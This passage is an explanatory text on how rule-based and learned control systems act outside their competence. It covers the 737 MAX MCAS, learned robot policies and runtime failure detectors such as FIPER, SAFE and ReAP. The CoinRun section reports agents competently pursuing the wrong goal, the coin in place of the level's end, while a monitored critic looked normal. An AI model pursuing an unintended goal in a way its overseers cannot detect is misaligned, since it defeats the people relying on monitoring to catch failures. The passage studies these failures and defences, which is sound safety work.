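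In both accidents, the stick shaker and warnings about airspeed and altitude were active, but none of them indicated that MCAS was responding to a bad sensor. Another alert, AOA DISAGREE, was designed to show when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Boeing intended it for every 737 MAX, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. According to a heading in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

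Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but didn't simulate a sensor failure that could cause this, so the test pilots didn't also have to deal with the stick shaker and the other warnings. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and correct it. The NTSB found that the crews of both accident flights, and of the Lion Air flight just before the first accident, didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

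### A partial check and a better one

The aircraft did have a unit between each sensor and the flight control computer that could detect an electrical fault, such as a broken wire or a short circuit. The unit would then stop marking the data as valid, a condition the FAA calls "detected failed." A bent vane or a wrongly calibrated sensor doesn't affect the circuit, so the unit passed on a wrong angle marked as valid, which the FAA calls "valid erroneous" data. The system's authors had given it a way to detect a limit, but only for electrical faults.

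After the accidents, Boeing rewrote the software to compare the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5°, MCAS doesn't activate and the pilots see a SPEED TRIM FAIL alert. Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow on the two sides of the aircraft. The differences in the two accidents, about 20° and 59°, were far above this limit. The new software also lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and limits it so that the pilots can still raise or lower the nose using the column alone.

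The comparison can't identify which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because MCAS matters in unusual manoeuvres and near a stall, and pilots can manage without it in normal flight. The new version is an authored system that detects a limit and usefully stops intervening.

### Faults that compensation hides

Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can camouflage a failure applies to faults that develop slowly, like the wear on the depot truck's brakes. Suppose a controller runs a pump to keep a water tank full. Customers use 4 litres a minute, and the pump can supply up to 10. A leak opens and grows by 1 litre a minute each day. The pump has to supply

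pump rate = customers' use + leak

The pump supplies 7 litres a minute on day 3 and 10 on day 6, and the tank stays full through day 6. On day 7 the pump would need to supply 11, which it can't do, so the level starts to fall. An operator who watches only the level sees no sign of trouble until the pump is already at its limit.

The controller's rule that it should pump faster when the level drops applied and worked on each of the first six days. The rising pump rate was visible from day 1, but nobody had written a rule about it. Bainbridge concluded that the automatic system should also monitor variables for unusual movement. An alarm at 6 litres a minute would have given the operator four days to find the leak before the pump reached its limit.

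People can hide a fault in the same way. On the Lion Air flight before the accident, the same aircraft had the same 20° difference between its sensors. The crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and reached their destination. According to a summary of the Indonesian accident investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019), the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody fixed the problem. In an assessment four months before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA first took this flight as evidence that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures.

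### Remote Agent in 1999

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a space probe. One part of the program planned activities, another carried them out, and a third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft that engineers had written. The third part let Remote Agent check whether a reading made sense given everything else it had observed, which MCAS had no way to do.

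Engineers tested Remote Agent with simulated faults. When an electronics unit seemed to fail, the system reactivated it. It identified a sensor as unreliable and ignored its readings. When a thruster seemed to be stuck off, it switched to a way of steering that didn't need that thruster.

Remote Agent did not detect a fault in its own code. During the first run, it was supposed to switch off the probe's ion engine but never sent the command. Its processes coordinated by sending each other signals, and a signal could arrive after a process had decided to wait but before it started waiting. The process would then wait forever for a signal that had already come. People on the ground noticed the fault because the engine was still running when the plan required it to be off. They stopped the run, and Remote Agent met its remaining objectives in a shorter run later that week.

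Two years earlier, NASA researchers had found an error of the same kind in another part of the program, using software that systematically tries different orders of events. In flight, the diagnosis part had no fault to detect, because its model described the spacecraft's hardware and the engine was following its last command.

### Situations that meet the same conditions

A rule tests a few facts and applies whenever they hold, whatever else is true. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts affect whether an action is a good idea, and the rule tests 3 of them. The rule then applies in all 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations of the other 17. Many of these combinations will never occur, but no author can think through all the ones that might.

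MYCIN's rules checked which bacterium was present and where, and a dying cholera patient met their conditions. MCAS checked the autopilot, the flaps and one sensor reading, so an aircraft with a faulty sensor met its conditions just as one about to stall did. In both cases the authors had left out a fact that would have changed the decision, so the procedure applied in situations well outside the system's competence.

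Each extra condition halves the number of combinations in which a rule applies. Boeing's rule now also requires the two sensors to roughly agree. That condition would have kept the rule from applying in both accidents, but the rule can still apply when both sensors are wrong by the same amount.

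## Why does a learned policy keep acting on unfamiliar inputs?

Unlike a written rule, a learned policy has no conditions to check before it acts. It is usually a *neural network*, a long calculation with many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The calculation gives a result for any input of the right size, so a policy trained on photos of streets will still produce an action for a photo of a houseboat with the same number of pixels.

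### No output for "none of these"

Suppose the depot's truck can steer left, straight on or right. The last layer of its network gives each action a score, which can be any number. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities. Writing *f*ₖ for the score of action *k*, its probability is

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σ exp(*f*ⱼ), summed over all actions *j*

An exponential is always positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Scores of 1, 2 and 0, for example, become 24%, 67% and 9%, so the truck goes straight. If the three scores were equal, each action would get a probability of one third, and the software would still pick one.

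Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which might have helped. It depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −99, −98 and −100 give the same 24%, 67% and 9%. If the network gave every action a very low score for the houseboat, the probabilities wouldn't show it.

Many robot policies skip softmax and output numbers directly, such as a steering angle or the movement of each joint. They can't output "none of these" either, because every number is a command, and even a steering angle of zero means "drive straight".

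### Confidence far from the training data

It is tempting to treat the highest probability as a measure of confidence and stop the truck when it is low. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this fails for a common type of network. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. The argument then goes as follows:

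1. Take almost any input and multiply it by larger and larger numbers, so that it moves away from the training data along a straight ray.
2. Beyond some distance, the ray stays in one region for good, because there are only finitely many regions and none of them curves inwards.
3. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to the distance.
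4. Softmax turns the growing gap into a probability that approaches one.

The proof requires that no two actions have identical slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

With two actions and a score gap of 0.5 times the distance *d*, the probability of the preferred action is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5*d*))

The network's confidence is 0.73 at distance 2, 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20, even though it has no more evidence at distance 20 than at distance 2.

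A threshold for rejecting uncertain inputs doesn't help, because these unfamiliar inputs produce high confidence. A common correction divides all the scores by a fixed number, the *temperature*, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the network still reaches a confidence of 0.993, but at distance 20 instead of 10. Hein and colleagues contrast such networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, radial basis function networks give every option about the same probability.

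### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern with images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards a single value. That value was close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input:

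*f*\* = the constant *c* that minimises (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*c*, *y*ᵢ)

Here *y*₁ to *y*₍N₎ are the correct answers in the training data and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. For a network trained to output probabilities, the constant is how often each answer occurred in training. If the depot's training drives went straight on 70% of the time, left 20% and right 10%, the predictions of a truck that followed this pattern would move towards those percentages in an unfamiliar place, so it would mostly drive straight on.

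Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the network. Training tunes each layer to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds, which together come close to the optimal constant solution.

The pattern held across eight datasets, with exceptions. Images that an attacker had altered to fool the network moved its outputs away from the constant. Speckled photographs did the same to a network that estimates people's ages. It predicted higher ages as the speckling increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

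The two results concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues' proof applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and they note that it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values have a maximum. A faulty scale that reports a 40,000 kg parcel is closer to their case. Kang and colleagues mostly studied inputs with strange content but numbers within the usual range, such as a photo of a houseboat. They observed a tendency but did not prove that it always holds. A truck that uses both a camera and a scale could show both effects.

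Drifting towards a constant makes a policy cautious only if the constant itself is cautious. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common labels, choosing one without looking at the image earns on average

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

One network learned to predict the points for each option. As the images became less familiar, its predictions moved towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the right answer in its training. These experiments involved single decisions about images, and Kang and colleagues left the study of multi-step policies to later work.

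### Small errors that add up

A policy that keeps acting on unfamiliar inputs can behave incoherently, make small errors that build up, or competently pursue the wrong goal. Incoherent behaviour is the easiest to notice. If a policy has memorised one route and moves at random when it starts anywhere else, a person watching will soon see that something is wrong.

Small errors are a particular problem in *imitation learning*, where engineers train a policy to copy an expert. Suppose the depot's training data came from a careful driver who always kept to the middle of the lane. The policy makes a small mistake and the truck drifts towards the kerb. The driver never went near the kerb, so the data contain no example of how to get back, and the policy's next command is more likely to be wrong too.

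Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage:

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

*J* is the total cost of a run of *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. π is the learned policy, π\* is the expert, and ε is the policy's chance of a mistake in the situations the expert encountered. The *T*² in the bound comes from multiplying *T* chances of a first mistake by up to *T* bad steps after it. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, independent mistakes would cost about 0.2 in total, while the bound allows 40. Some problems do produce this quadratic growth.

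In other tasks, an expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. If engineers also measure ε in the situations the policy itself gets into, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to *T*. Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, a training method that works towards this. The policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and engineers add these examples to the training data and retrain.

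Compounding errors are hard to catch early because each camera image differs only slightly from the one before. Unlike a planner with an execution monitor, a plain policy doesn't predict the result of its actions, so it has nothing to compare the next image with.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *goal misgeneralization*, a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Only the coin earned a reward, and it was always at the far right, next to a wall.

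In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Training had not favored getting the coin over going to the right-hand end, because both had earned the same reward in every training level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a simple program that always moves or jumps to the right, which collected it in 55.50% just by running into it. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

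Langosco and colleagues also replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. During training, a second network called the *critic* had learned to estimate how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. An engineer who monitored the critic for signs of trouble would therefore have seen high values just as the agent was failing.

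More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent could handle coins anywhere. But somebody has to think of varying the coin's position, just as they would have to think of a bridge's weight limit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes the training objective to minimise the policy's worst shortfall from the best achievable reward.

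### Why competent failures are hard to notice

Goal misgeneralization is hard to notice because the behaviour looks purposeful. Langosco and colleagues constructed paths through a grid to represent different kinds of failure, then calculated how likely each path was to have come from something pursuing a goal. A path to the correct goal scored 0.9999, and so did a path to the place where the goal used to be. The path representing a policy that had lost its skills scored only 0.07. An observer has to know where the goal is now to tell the first two paths apart.

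If every customer in the truck's simulated training lived at the end of a street, the truck might learn to drive to the end of the street, whatever the address. Sent to a house halfway along, it would drive smoothly past, stop at the last house and unload the parcel carefully. No sensor reading would be unusual, and someone watching from the pavement would see a normal delivery. Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures may also be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use all its skills to bring about a bad result.

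*Vision-language-action models*, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, have shown similar behavior. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several of them in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. When they changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. On one group of tasks, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one.

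A policy can get a better robustness score by ignoring its instructions. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that rewording the instructions changed the success rate of ACT, an older type of policy, by less than 1%, and suggests that this is because ACT doesn't use the instruction. The newer π0.5 did worse the further an instruction was from its training data, so it was at least responding to the words.

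### Failures that people can see

Many learned policies fail loudly, in the sense that a person in the room would notice. *Failing Forward* (2026) sorts 424 failures of a robot policy by their first cause. The robot failed to grasp the object in 63.0% of cases and attempted no action in 22.6%. It handled the wrong object in only 5.2%.

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran 320 trials on a cheap real robot arm and also found that unstable execution was the main source of failure. Their failure categories include the "repetition loop", in which the robot repeats a movement without making progress, and the "state mismatch", in which it carries on after something has gone wrong, for example by moving an empty gripper to the box after a failed grasp. Someone standing nearby can see both failures, but neither produces an error message.

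*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) trained policies on the same type of arm with 1,200 human demonstrations, then tested them on familiar objects, actions and spatial terms in combinations that the training instructions had left out. For the three policies that completed the full test, success fell from 67.5–73.3% on familiar combinations to 40.7–52.0% on new ones. The robots could usually make the required movements, succeeding in 81.7–89.2% of matched trials when a direct instruction removed the need to work out which object was meant.

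One task was to leave a certain number of objects in a bowl. All three policies failed every trial with a new combination, almost always by not moving. But not moving is correct if the bowl already holds the right number, so the user has to count the objects to tell whether a motionless robot has failed. In the other tasks, the robots mostly chose the wrong object or put it in the wrong place. A timer could detect a robot that freezes, but not one that puts the wrong cup in the bowl within the time limit.

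### How much robot policies degrade

In October 2025, Fei and colleagues found that policies with success rates of around 95% could fall below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. One of them, π0, dropped from 94.2% to 15.8% with a changed camera and to 6.6% with a changed starting position. *CogACT2* (2026) reports that π0's successor, π0.5, scored 84.4% overall on the same benchmark without training on the changes, with 78.4% for changed cameras and 73.6% for changed starting positions.

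A policy that succeeds under one set of changes can fail under another. LIBERO-PRO is a separate benchmark that also moves the objects to new positions. According to *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), π0's score fell from 92.3% on the original tasks to 0.0% after the objects were moved, and the score of the paper's own policy fell from 98.4% to 8.8%. The benchmark's results for changed tasks and reworded instructions are less certain, because *RageVLA* (2026) cites user reports of possible bugs in both, including one that the new wording never reached the policy.

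A larger test from November 2026 shows that policies can decline at very different rates. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ran seven policies through 93,800 simulated trials with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Success was 79–97% without disturbances and averaged 39.7–62.7% with them. The table gives the success rate under a disturbance as a percentage of the same policy's undisturbed rate:

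| Policy and disturbance | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, motion blur | 67.0 | 35.6 | 0.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, motion blur | 60.5 | 28.6 | 2.2 |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | about 68 | about 68 | about 68 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, distracting text in the instruction | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |

As motion blur increased, the first two policies got steadily worse, while TBD-VLA lost about a third of its successes at the mildest level and then hardly changed. OpenVLA-OFT collapsed at the mildest level of distracting text in the instruction, where five of the other policies kept 60–73% of their success. A depot that tested its truck only in light rain could not assume that the truck would do only slightly worse in heavy rain. Chen and colleagues judged each trial with LIBERO's own checker, so their figures don't show whether anything in the policy could have revealed the failures.

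Averages can also hide changes in individual runs. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated 80 simulated runs (20 for each of four household tasks), changing one factor at a time while keeping the starting conditions and random numbers the same. When they turned the camera slightly, the average success rate of their policy, GR00T N1.5, stayed at 73.8%, but four runs that had succeeded now failed and four that had failed now succeeded.

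They also recorded how far each run got. Under the strongest blur, every run failed, and none of the 59 that had succeeded without blur reached the first milestone. A moderate turn of the camera and a mild blur each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Among the runs that failed only because of the change, 36.4% of those with blur failed before the first milestone, compared with 19.0% of those with the turned camera.

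Better policies may fail later in a task. In *PACE-Bench* (2026), 29.1% of OpenVLA's failures happened while the robot was approaching or first touching an object. The stronger π0.5 never failed at those stages, and five of its ten failures happened while it was placing or inserting the object. Ten failures are too few for a firm conclusion, but the stage of a failure can matter in practice. If a delivery truck fails while loading, the parcel is still at the depot, but if it fails at the last step, the parcel could be outside the wrong house and harder to find.

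## Can a learned policy be made to signal unfamiliar situations?

A policy can't return "none of these", but engineers can add a *detector*, a program that monitors the policy and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. When the truck sets off for the houseboat, for example, the alarm can stop it or call the dispatcher. Most detectors compute a score at every step and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold, and they differ mainly in what the score measures.

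### What the score can measure

The policy's own confidence is the easiest score to get because the network already computes it, but it can be high even far from the training data. *SAFE* (2025) measured how well several scores separate failed robot runs from successful ones, using the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On tasks held back for testing, the best of four confidence scores reached only 0.54 for OpenVLA and 0.69 for another policy, π0-FAST.

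Engineers can help a learned policy signal unfamiliar situations by training an *ensemble*, several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights, and using the amount of disagreement between them as a score. On an ordinary street, training has pushed the networks towards the same answer, so five of them might output steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 degrees. On a quay, where training has not made them agree, they might output −20, 5, 14, 0 and 31. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed, and networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake. If every training delivery went to the end of the street, all five may steer past the right house without disagreeing.

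*Random network distillation* (RND) uses two networks that don't control the robot at all. The *target* network *g* has random weights that never change. Engineers train the *predictor* network *f* to reproduce the target's outputs on familiar inputs. The score for an observation *o* is the distance between the two outputs:

*s*(*o*) = ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖

The predictor has learned to copy the target's meaningless outputs only for familiar inputs, so its error tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones.

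### Testing a batch of inputs

One dark camera image may mean nothing, while a thousand slightly dark ones suggest a failing headlight. Rabanser and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing a batch of new images with a batch of old ones:

1. An image classifier turns each image into a short list of probabilities, one for each of ten classes.
2. For each class, a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the old probabilities with the new ones. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, *Z* = max |*F*₍old₎(*z*) − *F*₍new₎(*z*)|. If 30% of the old images but 70% of the new ones get a probability below 0.2, the gap at that point is 0.4.
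3. The method reports a shift if any gap is too large to be chance. Ten comparisons give chance ten opportunities, so each test uses a tenth of the usual 5% significance level.

The researchers altered pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing most of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that the method detected:

| Size of the shift | 10 images | 200 images | 10,000 images |
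|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 18% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 42% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 83% | 100% |
| All | 19% | 51% | 79% |

From 200 images, the method detected 28% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images and 70% of shifts that affected all of them. The test also can't detect whether a single image is unfamiliar. The depot could use it to find out that a camera had got worse over the week, but not to stop the truck at the first houseboat.

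Collecting a batch takes time, which matters for an agent that is already moving. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tested a simulated car that had learned to brake for obstacles. Their detector predicts the car's next state and tests whether its recent prediction errors average zero. Making the car accelerate 10% harder was enough to cause some collisions. The test needed about five seconds (50 steps of 0.1 seconds) to give a significant result, a long time in an emergency stop.

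### Setting the threshold

*Conformal calibration* uses successful runs to set the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Suppose the depot accepts false alarms on 10% of successful deliveries and has recorded 19 such deliveries.

1. Note the highest score that each delivery reached.
2. Sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 18th as the threshold.

If the next successful delivery is like the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the ranking. The probability that it falls in the top two places, and so exceeds the threshold, is 2/20, or 10%. With *M* recorded runs and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the score in position (*M* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

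This works for any score. Even a detector that produced random numbers would meet the 10% limit, because the guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs, not missed failures. The guarantee also requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Runs in an unfamiliar situation don't, so the guarantee no longer holds when the depot most needs the detector.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) used a threshold that changes over time, set at a calibrated distance from the average score of successful runs.

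A threshold also determines how much work the policy gets to do. *Coverage* is the share of tasks that the detector lets through, and *risk* is the share of those that fail. Suppose the depot ranks ten deliveries from the lowest score to the highest, and numbers 4, 8 and 10 fail:

| Deliveries let through | Coverage | Failures | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| First 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
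| First 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| First 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| All 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Number 4 could be the parcel that went to the wrong house on an ordinary street, and number 9 could be the houseboat that the truck reached safely. A perfect score would put all three failures last, so the truck could make seven deliveries with no risk. With a random score, the risk would stay at about 30% on average, however many deliveries the depot refused.

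### FIPER

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs, because failures can be dangerous to stage and nobody can list them all in advance. FIPER raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain at the same time. The policies it monitors learned from human demonstrations and plan several movements ahead with some randomness, so they can produce different plans from the same image.

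1. The engineers record successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.
2. They train an RND predictor on these runs. Its input is the policy's internal summary of each image, because differences in the summary are a better sign of failure than differences in the raw pixels.
3. While the robot works, FIPER samples a batch of plans from the policy at each decision and measures how scattered they are.
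4. It adds up each score over the most recent decisions, so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm.
5. It raises the alarm only if both sums are above their thresholds.

FIPER measures the scatter by *entropy*. It divides the space around the robot into small cells and counts how many of the planned positions fall into each. If *p*₍c₎ is the share in cell *c*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*₍c₎ log₂ *p*₍c₎

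Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and its eight plans split evenly between left and right. The positions are far apart, so their variance is large, but they fill only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. Eight plans in eight different cells would give 3 bits. Entropy therefore distinguishes a choice between two good routes from plans that show no consistent route.

The tests consisted of 1,500 simulated runs across three tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and 40 runs on real robots across two (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). In many runs the researchers changed something, such as the size of the blocks. In some of the pretzel runs they twisted the rope so that it sprang back after the robot put it down, which no detector could have predicted from the first image.

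FIPER detected 92% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the longest permitted run. It raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs, so where failures are rare, most of its alarms would be false. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of failures detected and the percentage of successful runs with no false alarm, was 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. FIPER's score ranged from 66% for sorting to 96% for the chair, which had only 20 test runs.

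The results depend heavily on how FIPER combines its scores and sets its thresholds:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate limit for each step | 92% | 65% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 84% |
| Either score is high | Separate limit for each step | 100% | 5% |
| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98% | 18% |

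The main results come from the first row, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. Each step gets its own limit, so a long run has many chances to exceed one. There are also only ten recorded runs. A new run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, so ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over targets from 10% down to 1%. They also chose each method's settings by its results on these same tasks, so all the methods may do somewhat worse on new ones.

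### Detectors that learn from failures

Each policy in the FIPER tests had a single task. A policy that follows written instructions gets new tasks all the time, and *SAFE* argues that treating every new task as a failure is too restrictive. Its detector is a small network that reads the policy's internal activations and is trained on both successful and failed runs. The paper found that failed runs from different tasks produced similar activations. Averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark, RND's AUROC fell from 0.75 on the tasks used for training to 0.66 on new ones, while SAFE's fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

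The detector in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) assesses an action before the robot carries it out, because a robot may look fine until it carries out a bad action. One network learns from successful and failed runs to estimate risk from the current camera images. Another predicts how that network would represent the scene after the proposed action. The detector raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high. The training target for a failed run rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark when the run went wrong. Swapping in actions from other runs of the same task lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy from 76% to 67%, so the actions did contribute to its estimates.

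They also retested the earlier detectors. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy, followed by how far into a failed run the first alarm came on average, counting a missed failure as 100%:

| Policy and tasks | FIPER | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 81%, at 81% | 69%, at 64% | 77%, at 33% |
| π0, LIBERO | 87%, at 52% | 87%, at 38% | 87%, at 40% |
| π0.5, two-armed robot | 82%, at 49% | 67%, at 61% | 79%, at 31% |
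| Fast-WAM, two-armed robot | 60%, at 59% | 56%, at 72% | 78%, at 59% |

With OpenVLA, FIPER was slightly more accurate than ReAP, but it raised the alarm, on average, four-fifths of the way through a run. On a real robot that folded cloth, FIPER's accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. A depot would have to test a detector on its own truck, since good results with one policy are weak evidence that it will work with another. ReAP was the most consistent of the three detectors, although its designers ran the comparison. It also needs failed runs to learn from.

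A detector's threshold can also become outdated. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the SAFE detector on a real robot with clutter, new objects and changed lighting that its calibration runs hadn't included. With π0 as the policy, the detector's F₁ score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures detected, averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration runs raised this to 0.54. An alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. F₁ doesn't count successful runs that were correctly left alone, so the constant alarm isn't the better detector, but the comparison shows how many failures both versions missed.

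Even a correct alarm may leave little time to respond. *LM-X* (2026) describes a policy that estimates its own uncertainty and warns when the estimate jumps. With false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the warning came an average of 1.54 seconds before the failure. That may be enough time to stop a robot arm, but it is hardly enough for a dispatcher to read the message.

### New but manageable

Most detectors that learn only from successful runs measure novelty, but an operator needs to know whether the agent will fail. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) illustrates the difference with a robot that has learned to stack cubes. If someone replaces one cube with a larger cube or a sphere, a strict detector, following a rule the article calls "everything new is dangerous", rejects the new object in either case, although the robot can still stack the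 larger cube and would fail only with the sphere.

It is hard to tell in advance which novelties are harmless. Haider and colleagues, also at Fraunhofer, tested similar changes on a simulated arm that had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 runs under the original conditions, in 56 with a sphere in place of the box, and in only 14 with a box twice as large in each dimension. The task differs from stacking, and doubling the dimensions is a big change, but someone relying on the stacking example would have expected the sphere to cause more trouble than the larger box.

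In the FIPER test runs, an alarm for every change would have produced false alarms and missed failures. The sorting policy succeeded in 57% of the runs with changed blocks or boxes, so most of the alarms in those runs would have been false. The stacking policy failed in 40% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Rabanser and colleagues also detected shifts that did no harm, including one between the official training and test images of a famous set of handwritten digits, where the sixes slant differently. They could separate harmful shifts from harmless ones by checking the classifier's answers on the most unusual images, but this requires somebody who knows the right answers.

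A learned system can fail on familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a system that reads traffic signs for a car designed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The system may also fail to learn a sign that is in the data, because its training settings favoured the best overall score. A novelty detector might flag the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it has no basis for flagging the third, because the training data covered it.

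A change can also be too small to detect and still ruin the result. In CoinRun, the only change is the position of a small yellow coin. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment in which the agent could hand the rest of a level over to an expert. The researchers plotted average reward against how often the agent handed over, a practical version of the risk-coverage curve. Neither an ensemble nor a method that draws a boundary around familiar data did better than handing over at random.

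Two simple methods worked best. One asked for help when the policy's confidence was low. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, which works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so has more chances to ask. Plaut points out that this succeeds only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal did damage, the agent could ask too late.

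### Did detection make the robot safer?

A detector improves safety only if its alarm comes early enough for a person or another program to prevent the harm. Haider and colleagues tested this with their robot arm, comparing three detectors. One measured the distance to the nearest familiar state, another measured the error in predicting a sequence of states, and the third measured the error in predicting the next state from the current state and action. All three distinguished changed conditions from the original ones well, with average AUROCs of about 0.9.

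The researchers then counted the runs in which the arm dropped the object on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm. They replayed each of these runs repeatedly, freezing the arm one step earlier each time, until the drop no longer happened. The last moment at which an alarm could have helped was on average 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change.

| Change | Successes in 100 runs | Runs with a drop | Preventable drops | Caught in time by the best detector |
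|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 14 | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 32% |

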